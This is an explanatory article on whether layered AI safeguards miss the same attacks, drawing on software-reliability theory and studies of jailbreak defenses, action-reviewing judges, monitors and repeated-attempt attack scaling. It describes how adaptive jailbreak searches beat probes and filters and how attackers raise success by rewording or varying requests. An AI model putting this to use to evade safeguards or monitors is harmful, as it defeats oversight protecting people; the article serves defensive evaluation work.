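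AI safeguards that work differently can share a weakness too, if they depend on the same model. Alotaibi and Ahmed studied seven defenses placed around one language model. They note that such a model's safety behavior is concentrated in the first few tokens (words or parts of words) of its answer. An input that pushes the model past those tokens may also mislead a probe, or a filter that uses the model's own estimates of how likely a piece of text is. Alotaibi and Ahmed treat this as a hypothesis to test, because other causes could produce the same overlap.

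### Twenty-seven programs for one missile defense problem

Another explanation is that some attempts are harder to catch, so two layers could miss the same ones even if they share no data, parts or designers. The best evidence that this can happen comes from software engineering.

In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers hoped to make critical software more reliable by having separate teams write their own versions of the same program. The computer would run all the versions and take a majority vote. This method, called N-version programming, could make software very reliable if programs written independently also failed independently.

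Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. The programs performed a missile defense task, deciding from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a version from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and checked the results against a 28th program that had already been through several million tests.

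Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed in less than 1% of cases. If they had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together in about 127 cases. They did so in 1,255, including two cases in which eight programs failed at once. The excess is about 100 standard deviations, far too large to be due to chance.

All the shared faults in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities, so bad habits learned at one university don't explain the result. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is false once a computer rounds the numbers. When checking whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one programmer allowed for an angle of zero but forgot that it can also be 180 degrees.

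The forgotten 180 degrees made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times. Every time the second program failed, so did the first. Counting only failures from this error, φ is 0.40, which looks moderate but is the highest value possible when the two failure rates differ this much.

Knight and Leveson were careful not to overgeneralize their result, since they had tested one small problem and most of the students had less than a year of programming experience outside their degrees. Some supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment anyway, and the two replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that critics had described their work inaccurately.

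Knight and Leveson also calculated how well the programs in their experiment would do in groups of three with a majority vote. On average, the groups were about ten times as reliable as single programs (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001, *Modelling software design diversity*). The experiment is therefore not proof that redundant software doesn't work, although it is sometimes remembered that way. But some groups were worse than some single programs, so the average doesn't guarantee how any particular system will perform.

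### Why independent work produces shared failures

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained mathematically how this could happen. They give each input a difficulty, θ, which is the share of all the programs people might write that would fail on it. Two programs written independently both fail on that input with probability θ². Averaged over all inputs, the probability that both fail is

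average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term on the right is the prediction under independence. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. It can't be negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. Inputs are almost never equally hard, so even teams that work independently should expect correlated failures.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate the result with two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails 40% of the time, and under another 60%. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of the 25% expected from independent coins. Seeing tails on the first coin makes the 60% condition more likely, which makes tails on the second coin more likely too.

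The same reasoning applies to safeguards. Suppose that 90% of harmful attempts are ordinary and each of two layers misses 5% of them. The other 10% are hard, and each layer misses 55% of those. Each layer then misses 10% of all attempts. Of 1,000 attempts, both layers miss about 2 of the 900 ordinary ones and about 30 of the 100 hard ones. The leakage is 3.25% and φ is 0.25, even though the layers fail independently within each group.

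An attacker who works out which attempts are hard to catch will stop sending the others. Leakage then rises to 30%, while φ falls to zero because all the attempts are now equally hard to catch. Protection can therefore be very poor even when φ is low. Like a miss rate, φ depends on the mix of attempts, which a persistent attacker can change.

Differences in difficulty matter even more when failures are rare. In a made-up example from Littlewood and colleagues, a program fails on 0.58% of inputs on average. Two programs would both fail on 0.0034% of inputs if their failures were independent, but they actually both fail on 0.37%, about 110 times as many. The second program still prevents more than a third of the failures. Eckhardt and Lee did a similar calculation for majority voting, using an invented but plausible spread of difficulty. Five programs voting together failed about 100 times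 less often than one program, compared with more than 100,000 times less often if failures were independent.

### Layers with different blind spots

Eckhardt and Lee's result suggests that training refusals and classifiers separately, as OpenAI does, may not be enough to decorrelate their failures, because the same attempts could still be hard for both to stop. The layers also need to differ in which attempts they tend to miss.

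Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs written by deliberately different methods. Each method has its own difficulty for each input, and the formula becomes

probability that both fail = (average of θA) × (average of θB) + covariance of θA and θB

Covariance measures whether inputs that are hard for method A also tend to be hard for method B. Unlike variance, it can be negative, so the two methods can in theory fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

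To see how, change one detail of the example with ordinary and hard attempts. Each layer still misses 55% of a hard tenth of the attempts and 5% of the rest, but now the two layers struggle with different tenths. Both layers miss 55% × 5% of the attempts in either hard group and 5% × 5% of the remaining 80%, so the leakage is

0.2 × 0.55 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0075, or 0.75%.

That is less than a quarter of the 3.25% that the pair let through when both layers were weak against the same attempts, and slightly better than the 1% expected if the layers failed independently. Each layer alone still misses 10%.

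Littlewood and colleagues doubted that anyone could justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project. They thought it more likely that programs written by different methods would fail on many of the same inputs, but with less overlap than programs written by one method. They also warned that if a different method fails often enough, pairing it with the best method gives a worse result than using the best method twice. A developer choosing between two second layers therefore has to weigh how different each one is from the first layer against how much it misses.

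### How many layers is a stack worth?

Yang proposes a way to express overlap as a number of layers. Take the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates, which for two layers is the square root of their product and for three is the cube root. Then ask how many independent layers with that miss rate would leak as much as the real stack does. The answer is the number of multiplication-equivalent layers:

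ln(joint miss rate) / ln(geometric-mean miss rate)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the joint miss rate is the share of attempts that every layer misses. Yang tested AI judges that review the actions an AI agent proposes and decide whether to block them. Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of 560 actions that they ought to have blocked, and both missed the same 29, or 5.2%. The pair is therefore worth

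ln(0.052) / ln(0.105) = 1.3 layers.

If the judges had failed independently, they would have missed 1.1% together and scored 2.

The three layers in the running example have a geometric-mean miss rate of 10%. Because the trick beats all three, together they are worth 1.97 layers. Adding the fourth layer, which has the same weakness, raises that to just under 2. More layers like it would never bring the total to 2, because the trick keeps leakage above 1%.

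Like φ, this measure is hard to interpret when the layers' miss rates differ. If the 5% of attacks that the classifier misses are all among the 20% that refusal training misses, the pair also scores 1.3, even though refusal training adds nothing to the classifier. The two judges have equal miss rates and would have scored 1 if they had missed exactly the same attacks, so their 1.3 shows that the second judge adds some protection. For this reason, Yang reports the lowest possible score beside each result.

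By design, the measure also doesn't depend on how accurate the layers are. Two independent layers that each miss half of all attempts score a perfect 2 but let through 25% of attempts, almost five times as many as the two judges, which score 1.3.

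## Do real AI safeguards miss the same attacks?

Real AI safeguards often miss the same attacks, especially when the layers work in similar ways. How much their misses overlap depends on who is attacking and what counts as a miss, and the two most direct studies differ on both. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked seven jailbreak defenses with software that adapted to each one. Yang tested layers that review an AI agent's actions, without an attacker trying to evade them.

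### Seven safeguards around an old model

Alotaibi and Ahmed put their seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023 that is easy to jailbreak. They chose a weak model because the correlation between two layers' misses is undefined if either layer never misses. They then repeated the tests on Llama 2, another small model from 2023, which refuses much more often.

The strongest safeguard was a guard model, a separate language model trained to judge prompts and answers against a safety policy. Two probes read Vicuna's internal activity, one midway through its processing and one early on. A likelihood filter blocked text to which the model assigned low probability, and an odd-text filter checked for unusual strings without using a model. A refusal prompt, which was a standing instruction, encouraged the model to decline. The last safeguard, a scramble-and-vote defense, slightly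 garbled several copies of the prompt and returned an answer typical of the majority.

For each of 100 harmful behaviors from a public benchmark, an automated search used information about how a given layer worked to look for a prompt that would beat it. One attempt in this study is a whole search, which typically tried about 720 candidates before selecting one, so the success rates below are much higher than the chance that a single message gets through. Each figure comes from 300 attempts.

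| Safeguard in place | Success of first attack | Success of second attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% |
| Scramble and vote | 65% | 19% |
| Likelihood filter | 72% | 24% |
| Middle probe | 73% | 21% |
| Odd-text filter | 74% | 24% |
| Early probe | 75% | 21% |
| Refusal prompt | 75% | 7% |

Only the guard made a large difference to the first attack. Scramble and vote helped a little, and the other five results were too close to 74% to distinguish from having no safeguard.

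The second attack used a different kind of automated search, with about a thirtieth of the effort. It did worse than the first attack everywhere except against the guard, which it beat on 19% of attempts. Alotaibi and Ahmed note that the other 81% failed, but 78% failed with no safeguard at all. This comparison is somewhat biased against the guard, because searches against a defended model started from prompts that the search against the undefended model had already produced. The best layer against this attack was the refusal prompt, which had not helped against the first.

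An attacker could try both attacks. At least one of them beat the guard on 64 of the 300 attempts (21%), compared with 228 (76%) for the bare model. The guard was still by far the most useful layer, but a developer who had tested it only against the first attack would have estimated its miss rate at about 3% instead of 21%.

### Three meanings of "the same attacks"

An attacker might get virus-growing instructions past a filter with one prompt and past a guard with a different prompt. Both layers have then failed on the same behavior, but each might have caught the prompt that beat the other. Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three quantities that are easy to confuse here.

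*Shared vulnerability* is the extent to which attackers can get the same harmful behaviors past each layer when they can write a new prompt for each layer. *Joint failure* is the extent to which two layers miss the same prompt, which is the quantity the two-layer formula requires. *Stack leakage* is the success rate of attacks on all the layers together, as deployed. These measures are not interchangeable. For example, a prompt that beats two layers at once may be hard to find even if each layer is easy to beat separately.

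To measure joint failure, Alotaibi and Ahmed collected the 800 prompts that their searches had produced, 100 for each layer and 100 for the bare model, and gave every prompt to every layer. The likelihood filter and the early probe blocked none of them, so whether an attack succeeded against either layer depended only on the model. Their results therefore always matched, which gave them a φ of 1 but doesn't show a severe shared weakness. The odd-text filter blocked 7 prompts and the middle probe blocked 30, while the guard blocked 786.

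A high φ can therefore mean that two layers are doing nothing. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend scoring the undefended model on the same prompts to reveal such layers.

The same check also showed that a layer can block many prompts and still add almost no protection. On Llama 2, the middle probe blocked 514 of 800 prompts, but nearly all of those would have failed against the bare model anyway, so the two sets of results had a φ of 0.965. The odd-text filter blocked only 295, but many of those would have succeeded.

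### Two attacks on no defense at all

For shared vulnerability, φ was between 0.49 and 0.65 in the 15 pairs that did not include the guard. These values are large enough to remove about half or more of the benefit of adding a second, equally good layer.

To check whether the layers were responsible for the shared misses, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran a control. They attacked the model without safeguards three times, from different random starting points, and calculated φ between the runs. The average was 0.62, and the values ranged from 0.56 to 0.66. Only five of the 15 pairs of layers were above that average, and the highest was 0.646, so the study can't distinguish any pair of safeguards from runs with no safeguards on this measure.

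Most of the correlation arises because some behaviors are easier to elicit from Vicuna than others, whichever safeguard is in place. When Alotaibi and Ahmed adjusted for how easily each behavior could be elicited from the model without safeguards, the average φ fell from 0.585 to 0.171. Eckhardt and Lee described the same effect of uneven difficulty in software.

The pairs that include the guard look much better, with φ between 0.01 and 0.11, but this is mostly because a large gap between two layers' miss rates limits how high φ can be. If one layer misses 3% of attempts and the other misses 72%, φ cannot exceed about 0.11. The guard and the likelihood filter are at that limit, so their low φ does not show that they miss different attacks.

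The results don't settle whether the layers' dependence on one model also causes them to overlap, as Alotaibi and Ahmed had suspected. Other possible causes include the way the benchmark was written and the automated grader that judged every answer. Alotaibi and Ahmed suggest testing their suspicion by training the model to keep refusing beyond the first few words of its answers, leaving the other layers unchanged, and seeing whether φ falls.

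### Attacking the whole stack

Developers can estimate a stack's leakage without attacking the whole stack, by testing each layer separately and counting the behaviors for which the attack beat every layer. Alotaibi and Ahmed compared this estimate with real attacks on the assembled stack.

| Stack | Measured leakage | Predicted from separate tests | Best layer alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven layers, Vicuna | 2% | 2% | 3% |
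| Six layers without the guard, Vicuna | 57% | 47% | 65% |
| Six layers without the guard, Llama 2 | 6% | 1% | 5% |

With the guard in place, so few attacks succeeded that the comparison is uninformative. Without it, the prediction was too optimistic on both models. On Vicuna, the other five layers were predicted to remove 17 percentage points of leakage beyond what the best layer removed, but they removed 7. On Llama 2, they removed none. Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked four pairs of layers on Vicuna, and no pair did better than its stronger layer alone.

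The prediction in the table already accounts for overlap because it counts the behaviors that defeated every layer rather than multiplying miss rates. Multiplying the six success rates would give 14%, but that figure is meaningless because it counts the model's own refusals six times, once in each rate.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between the layers, but some of it could be luck. The prediction counts an attack on a behavior only if it succeeds in every separate test, whereas one success is enough against the assembled stack. Their control allows a rough estimate of this effect. Two runs against the bare model, each succeeding 74% of the time with a φ of 0.62 between them, would both succeed on about 67% of behaviors. The prediction method would therefore show a 7-point improvement from two safeguards that don't exist. The actual gaps for the four pairs were 7 to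 9 points, so luck might account for most of them. With six separate tests, an attack has more chances to fail by bad luck. Whatever the cause, the error makes the stack look better than it is.

### Rules and judges

Yang's layers deal with a different danger, that an AI agent (a model that can act on a computer) might delete a database or publish a password. Developers therefore check each action before it runs. One layer was a list of 174 rules that look for patterns in a command's text. The other four were language models acting as judges, three versions of Claude and one recorded as GPT-5.5. Yang tested all five on the same 560 actions, all of which they should have blocked.

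The two judges in the earlier example jointly missed 5.2% of these actions instead of the predicted 1.1%. Pairing one of those judges with the rule layer worked much better. The rule layer missed 13.4% alone, so multiplication predicts that this pair would jointly miss 1.4%. The pair missed 7 of the 560 actions, or 1.3%.

A plausible reason is that the rules match text without using a model, whereas the judges all interpret meaning and may misread the same cases. Using a second judge from another company did not help much. Yang later added a judge from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Together, the DeepSeek judge and GPT-5.5 were worth only 1.26 multiplication-equivalent layers when escalations counted as misses. The corresponding figures for the original layers are below.

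| Stack | Escalations count as caught | Escalations count as missed |
|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 1.21 to 1.57 | 1.22 to 1.44 |
| All four judges | 1.79 | 1.65 |
| Rules and one judge | 1.80 to 2.13 | 1.86 to 2.09 |

An escalation is a verdict that sends the action to a human for review, so it can stop an action only if a human is there to review it. GPT-5.5 escalated 47 of the 560 actions, far more than any other layer. It missed 1.4% of actions if escalations count as caught, which made it easily the best judge, but 9.8% if they count as missed, which was ordinary. Counting them as missed also removed much of the apparent advantage of its pairings with the other judges. The contrast between rules and judges remained. The pair of judges that had jointly missed 29 actions now missed 35, while the rules and their partner still missed 7.

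Yang also measured how much the rule layer or a fourth judge would add to a stack of three judges. With escalations counted as misses, the rule layer caught between 17 and 28 of the actions that all three judges had missed, depending on which three they were. A fourth judge caught between 0 and 13. An extra pack of rules for cloud computing reduced the rule layer's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, which would have looked like a safety gain for the stack to someone who measured that layer alone, but the pack caught nothing that the judges had all missed.

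On a separate group of actions, mostly involving cloud services that the rules were not written for, the rules missed 53% of the actions they should have blocked. Even if the two layers fail independently, a layer with that miss rate lets through about half of what the other layer misses.

Yang does not claim that rules and judges are independent. With only seven joint misses, a 95% confidence interval for the true joint miss rate runs from about 0.5% to 2.6%, so the pair could be missing almost twice as many attacks as multiplying their separate miss rates would predict. A formal test, with limits Yang set before running it, did not establish independence. On another research team's collection of risky commands, every layer missed most cases, and the rule-and-judge pairs were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence.

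The bigger reservation is that nobody was attacking. Someone who knew the rules could write a command that matched none of them, and the rule layer would contribute nothing. *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organization FAR.AI, describes a test pipeline built from open models. The pipeline stopped every generic attack on a set of weapons-related requests but failed 71% of the time against an attack designed for its layers.

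### When the monitor and the model share a blind spot

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) tested whether monitors do as well on requests the model would answer as on requests it would refuse. The test involved no attacker and used Gemma 4, a recent open model from Google. Karne had each of 647 harmful requests written in three versions that asked for the same thing but differed in how openly they stated the harm.

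Gemma answered 12 of the bluntest versions and 340 of the most indirect ones at least once in eight tries. Human and automated graders rated most of the newly answered requests harmful. Seven monitors, including four text classifiers and two probes, also flagged fewer requests as the wording became more indirect, so they were weakest on the versions Gemma was most likely to answer.

The middle version of the requests illustrates the two-layer formula. Gemma answered 11% of them, and an open classifier called Qwen3Guard missed 11%. If these failures were independent, 1.2% of the requests would get past both. But Qwen3Guard missed 31% of the requests that Gemma answered, so about 3.4% got past both, nearly three times what a developer would have calculated from the separate miss rates. These rates correspond to a φ of roughly 0.22. The classifier still stopped more than two-thirds of the requests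 that Gemma answered.

Adding more monitors did not help much. Of the 21 possible pairs of monitors, 15 missed requests together more often than they would have if their misses were independent. Karne examined the 344 requests that Gemma refused when they were worded bluntly but answered when they were worded more softly. With each monitor set to flag 1% of harmless prompts, the best one missed 153 of the 344. The best pair missed 108, but it also flagged more harmless prompts, 1.8% in total. Loosening the best single monitor to that same rate would have reduced its misses to 116, so the pair caught only eight more requests than one monitor with the same rate of false alarms.

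Karne traced the problem to the model and the monitors both treating blunt wording as a sign of harm. Training can change this, at least for the monitors. After training on harmful and harmless requests in all three wordings, Qwen3Guard caught 89% of a held-out set of indirect requests that Gemma answers, up from 24%. It also raised more false alarms on harmless questions that contain violent words, such as how to kill a computer process.

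### Do probes notice different things?

The most encouraging evidence comes from Anthropic. Cunningham and colleagues compared a probe inside Claude Sonnet 4 with two separate classifiers, using about 7,000 exchanges saved from earlier attacks by human testers. The probe's scores correlated less with the better classifier's scores than the two classifiers' scores did with each other. This is surprising, since all three had learned from largely the same training conversations. Presumably the model's internal activity contains something that a classifier reading the text misses.

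Averaging the probe's score with the better classifier's score stopped more attacks than using either alone or averaging the two classifiers' scores. All the systems had the same false alarm rate, 0.1% of ordinary conversations, so the gain didn't come from blocking more of those conversations. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights in each average using the same data they tested on, which slightly inflates the results, but equal weights did almost as well for the probe and the classifier.

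However, averaging two scores produces one better layer, not the second layer that the multiplication argument assumes. In Anthropic's production system, the average applies only to exchanges that the probe escalates, so it cannot catch a harmful exchange that the probe scores too low to escalate.

Karne's two probes did worse than Anthropic's, missing 259 and 270 of the 344 requests. Three of the four text classifiers missed fewer, and averaging scores beat the best single monitor for only one of the 21 pairs. Karne's probes were trained on 3,000 public examples and monitored only the request. Anthropic's probe had far more training data and monitored the answer as the model wrote it, which may explain much of the difference. If so, a developer can't assume that a probe will complement a classifier just because it works differently.

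A probe that catches most ordinary harmful requests can also fail against an attacker who adapts to it. The middle probe in Alotaibi and Ahmed's study caught 89 of 100 plainly worded harmful requests to Vicuna, but none of the prompts from the search that adapted to it. Anthropic's comparison used stored attacks that were not designed to fool that combination of probe and classifier. Anthropic later had people attack the finished system, but a test of the whole system can't show how often its parts miss the same attacks.

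### From test stacks to frontier systems

The figures from Vicuna and Llama 2 are a poor guide to the leakage of a current system, because both models are small and old, and most of the safeguards around them did almost nothing. But Yang's judges and Karne's Gemma 4 are much more recent and still shared many of their misses, so the overlap isn't limited to old models.

A frontier developer's blocking layers are mostly language models or parts of them. Anthropic's production classifier is a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5 that guards another Claude model. Yang's evidence suggests that, in which attacks they miss, layers like these are more likely to behave like two judges than like a judge and a list of rules. Text patterns work reasonably well for dangerous commands, which have a fairly fixed form, but poorly for requests for weapons advice, which can be phrased in endless ways. Anthropic's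 probe is a reason to hope that the misses overlap less than Yang found between judges.

The biggest change since Vicuna is that the layers fail much less often, which makes φ harder to measure. Even on Llama 2, where the first attack beat the bare model only 15% of the time, the control values ranged from 0.17 to 0.50, which is too wide to be useful. GPT-6 Astra responds safely to 98.2% of biology jailbreaks, so a thousand such prompts would produce only about 18 failures for testing whether the classifiers catch what the model misses.

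Those few cases matter a great deal, because even a modest φ makes multiplication badly wrong for layers this good. Two layers that each miss 1% of attacks, with a φ of 0.2, close to the value for Gemma and Qwen3Guard, would together leak 0.21% instead of 0.01%. (These numbers are illustrative, and no developer has published φ for such a pair.)

A developer with enough saved attacks could tell whether its layers miss attacks independently. In a collection of 7,000, like Anthropic's, two independent layers would both miss about one attack, while layers with a φ of 0.2 would both miss about 15. The saved attacks would have to be varied, because 15 copies of one successful jailbreak would show only that the jailbreak works. Anthropic's published correlation is between the scores its classifiers assign, so it can't be used to work out how many attacks they both missed.

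## What does a small leak rate become when the attacker can keep trying?

A missile defense that leaks 0.1% of warheads has about a 90% chance of stopping an attack of 100. The same calculation applies to someone who sends a chatbot 100 harmful prompts. If each attempt gets past the safeguards with probability p, and the attempts are independent, all N of them fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so

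chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^N

In the running example, the three layers leak 0.1% of attempts if they fail independently, and 1.07% if 1% of attempts use a trick that beats all three. (Both figures are still illustrative.)

| Attempts | Leakage of 0.1% | Leakage of 1.07% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1.07% |
| 10 | 1% | 10% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 66% |
| 1,000 | 63% | over 99.99% |

The attacker reaches an even chance of success after about 690 attempts in the first case and 65 in the second.

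Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the same formula but warn that it may not hold when requests differ in difficulty or attackers adapt. For a given average leak rate, differences in difficulty make repeated attempts succeed less often than the formula predicts, while adaptation can make them succeed much more often.

### A blind spot in the attempt or in the request

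The 66% figure assumes that every new attempt has its own 1% chance of using the trick. Suppose instead that the weakness belongs to particular requests. For example, the safeguards might overlook one obscure toxin because it appeared in none of their training examples. If 1% of requests have such a weakness, anyone making one of those requests succeeds on the first attempt. Everyone else faces a leakage of about 0.07% per attempt, and asking again does not give their request the weakness. The chance that 100 repeats of one request succeed is then

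0.01 + 0.99 × [1 − (1 − 0.0007)^100] = 0.077, or about 8%.

A test with one attempt per request would measure a 1.07% leak rate in both cases. But if 1,000 people each had a different request and tried it 100 times, about 660 would succeed in the first case and 77 in the second. Of those 77, 10 would get their answer immediately.

The 8% is slightly lower than the 9.5% for layers with no shared weakness because the example keeps each layer's overall miss rate fixed.

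An attacker can escape the second case by changing the request. Suppose several requests would serve the attacker equally well, and each has an independent 1% chance of falling in the blind spot. If the attacker divides 100 attempts among m of them, all attempts fail with probability 0.99^m × 0.9993^100.

| Different requests tried | Attempts at each | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
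| 1 | 100 | 8% |
| 10 | 10 | 16% |
| 50 | 2 | 44% |
| 100 | 1 | 66% |

With 100 different requests, the attacker is back to the 66% of the first case. But the requests have to differ in a way that affects whether the safeguards block them. New wording helps if the weakness is in how the safeguards process certain phrases, but not if it is in how they handle a whole subject. In Karne's experiment, Gemma 4 answered far more of the harmful requests when they were worded indirectly.

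Any published figure for repeated attempts therefore depends on how varied the attempts were. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety testing, notes that near-duplicates, independently sampled variations and adaptive attacks produce different curves. It recommends that testers report how diverse their attempts were and choose the number of attempts in advance, so they can't pick a favorable number afterward.

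### When some requests are harder than others

Real requests probably have a range of success rates, rather than either always working or almost never working. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives each harmful request its own probability of success, θ, which stays the same on every attempt. It assumes that θ varies between requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The average of θ is α / (α + β). With a smaller α, more requests have a θ close to zero, so almost every attempt at them fails.

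A request with success probability θ remains unanswered after N attempts with probability (1 − θ)^N. Averaging this over the Beta distribution gives the share of requests still unanswered:

Γ(α + β) × Γ(β + N) / [Γ(β) × Γ(α + β + N)]

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. When N is large, Γ(β + N) / Γ(α + β + N) is close to N^(−α), so

share still unanswered ≈ C × N^(−α), where C = Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)

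A curve of this form is called a power law. After N attempts, the requests still unanswered are mostly those with a θ below about 1/N, because an attacker would expect to have succeeded with the others by then. Near zero, the Beta distribution's density is proportional to θ^(α−1), so the share of requests with θ below 1/N is proportional to N^(−α).

Feng and colleagues use α = 0.4 and β = 4 in a simulation. With these values, the average success rate is 0.4 / 4.4, or 9%, and C is 1.69. After 100 attempts at each request, the share of requests still unanswered is 1.69 × 100^(−0.4), or 27%, so attackers have answers to about 73%. After 1,000 attempts, they have answers to 89%. If every request had the same 9% success rate, they would have answers to over 99.9% after 100 attempts.

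The curve flattens because the easy requests succeed early, leaving the hard ones. A first attempt at a random request succeeds 9% of the time. After 100 failed attempts at a request, the next attempt succeeds with probability α / (α + β + 100), which is 0.4%. After 1,000 failures it is 0.04%. The probability falls even though the safeguards haven't changed, because a long run of failures is evidence that the request is hard.

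The 73% is the chance of getting an answer to one randomly chosen request by repeating it. Feng and colleagues distinguish this from the case of an attacker who picks a new random request for every attempt. That attacker has a 9% chance each time and is almost certain to get at least one answer within 100 attempts. The second calculation suits a developer who wants to know whether anything will leak, while the first is closer to the situation of an attacker who needs one particular answer.

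Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, had already explained how the average over many requests can follow a power law when the individual requests don't. They examined attacks using 159 harmful requests on several models, including versions of Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini. For each request, the chance that every attempt failed fell exponentially, as (1 − θ)^N implies, but the average over all requests followed a power law on most of the models. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that this requires the requests' success rates to be concentrated near zero in a particular way. On one small model, Llama 3 8B, the attackers eventually succeeded on every request, so the success rates weren't concentrated in this way and the average didn't follow a power law.

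Some requests might have no chance of succeeding, perhaps because a filter always blocks them. If these make up a share π of all requests, the share that has succeeded levels off at 1 − π however long the attacker continues. Such requests are hard to identify by testing, because a request that succeeds 3% of the time would still fail every attempt in about 5% of 100-attempt tests.

### Forecasting 1,000 attempts from 100

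Testing every request thousands of times is expensive, so Feng and colleagues built a forecasting method, called SABER, on the power law. A tester tries each request n times, measures the attack success rate after n attempts (written ASR@n, the share of requests answered at least once), and estimates α from how many times each request succeeded. The forecast for N attempts is

ASR@N = 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n / N)^α

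If α is 0.4 and half the requests have been answered after 100 attempts, the forecast is that 80% will have been answered after 1,000 attempts (1 − 0.5 × 0.1^0.4).

Feng and colleagues tested the method with three automated attacks on two models, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B. Two automated judges decided which answers were harmful, giving 12 combinations of attack, model and judge. The researchers made 10,000 attempts at each of 159 requests so they could calculate the actual ASR@1000, then used the method to forecast it from only 100 attempts per request. The forecasts were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points.

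A simpler method, which put each request's observed success rate p into 1 − (1 − p)^N, was off by 12.04 points. It assigns zero chance of success to any request that failed in all 100 attempts, so it underestimates how often repeated attempts succeed. For one attack on GPT-4.1-mini, the actual success rate was 92.6%, while the simpler method predicted 77.2% and SABER predicted 89.4%.

The remaining errors also tended to be underestimates, which are the dangerous kind for a developer. The worst was a forecast of 82.5% when the true figure was 88.6%. The Beta distribution passed a statistical test of fit in 9 of the 12 combinations, and the forecasts were still fairly accurate in the other three.

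The same experiments show that a developer who uses first-attempt success to decide which attack to fix can choose the one that is less dangerous when the attacker keeps trying. Against GPT-4.1-mini, the fitted curves imply that one attack succeeded about 27% of the time on its first attempt and another about 15%. By 15 attempts the second attack was ahead, and after 1,000 it had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the first. The first attack worked quickly on some requests, but there were more requests on which it almost never worked, so its α was only 0.16, compared with 0.37 for the second.

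Feng and colleagues say in one passage that risk grows quickly with more attempts when α is small. Their formula implies the opposite, because the share still unanswered falls more slowly when α is small.

Nguyen and colleagues found another reversal on the old model Vicuna. One attack led another by 32 percentage points under the original settings and trailed it by 50 under new ones. The researchers changed both the number of answers each attack could collect and how one attack organized its search, so the result doesn't show how much of the reversal came from the number of attempts alone.

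### Repetition also multiplies a judge's mistakes

In all these experiments, an automated judge decides whether an attempt succeeded. If the judge wrongly counts 1% of harmless answers as successes, a tester who makes 100 attempts at each request will record at least one success on about 63% of requests, even if the model never helps.

Nguyen and colleagues sent each of 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, an old model, 100 times without changing the wording. When they asked only once, none of the requests succeeded under any of their three methods of judging. After 100 repeats, the success rate was 100% under a method that only looked for refusal phrases, but 50% when a language model also considered how specific and convincing each answer was. Some of the answers were incoherent or unrelated to the request. Even the lower figure suggests that a single refusal is weak evidence that a model will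 keep refusing.

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) tested how much a judge's randomness affects measured attack success by requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row, instead of one, to count an attack as successful. The measured success rate fell by 12 to 24 percentage points. The drop disappeared when they set the judge to give the same verdict every time, so it came from the judge and not the attacks. The tests were small, but they are a reason to be careful with differences of a few points between published success rates.

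### Is the curve really a power law?

Biroli (2026) argues in *Escaping Alignment* that the power law is only an approximation, because its exponent changes as attempts accumulate. Biroli made 10,000 attempts at each of 400 harmful requests on two small open models. A true power law has a constant exponent α, but in Biroli's data α rose from about 0.1 after two attempts to more than 2 after several hundred.

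Biroli's explanation is that extremely resistant requests are rarer than a Beta distribution implies. In his model, the logarithm of a request's success rate follows a bell curve, so fewer requests have success rates very close to zero. Attackers therefore get through the hard requests sooner, and a power law fitted to the first 100 attempts overestimates how many requests will remain unanswered. This might explain some of SABER's underestimates, although Biroli didn't test the same models or attacks.

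He fitted both statistical models to the first 100 attempts and forecast the results up to 10,000. His forecasts of the share still unanswered were typically wrong by a factor of about 1.2. Forecasts from the Beta distribution were wrong by a factor of 1.7 on one AI model and nearly 2 on the other. His model also did better with a stricter judge, which matters because the main judge was very lenient. When people reviewed a sample of the answers it had flagged on one of the AI models, they considered only 14% harmful, compared with 79% for a stricter judge.

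Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, take a third position. They find a power law when the attack is weak compared with the model's safety training. When the attack is strong, the share still unanswered falls much faster:

share still unanswered ≈ C × N^(−ν) × e^(−μN)

The exponent ν has the same role as α. The second factor, e^(−μN), declines exponentially, and μ is above zero when even the safest request has some minimum chance of producing a harmful answer on each attempt. With such a minimum, repeated attempts at any request will produce a harmful answer before long. In tests, a small Llama model showed the faster exponential decline under attack, while a stronger GPT model followed the power law.

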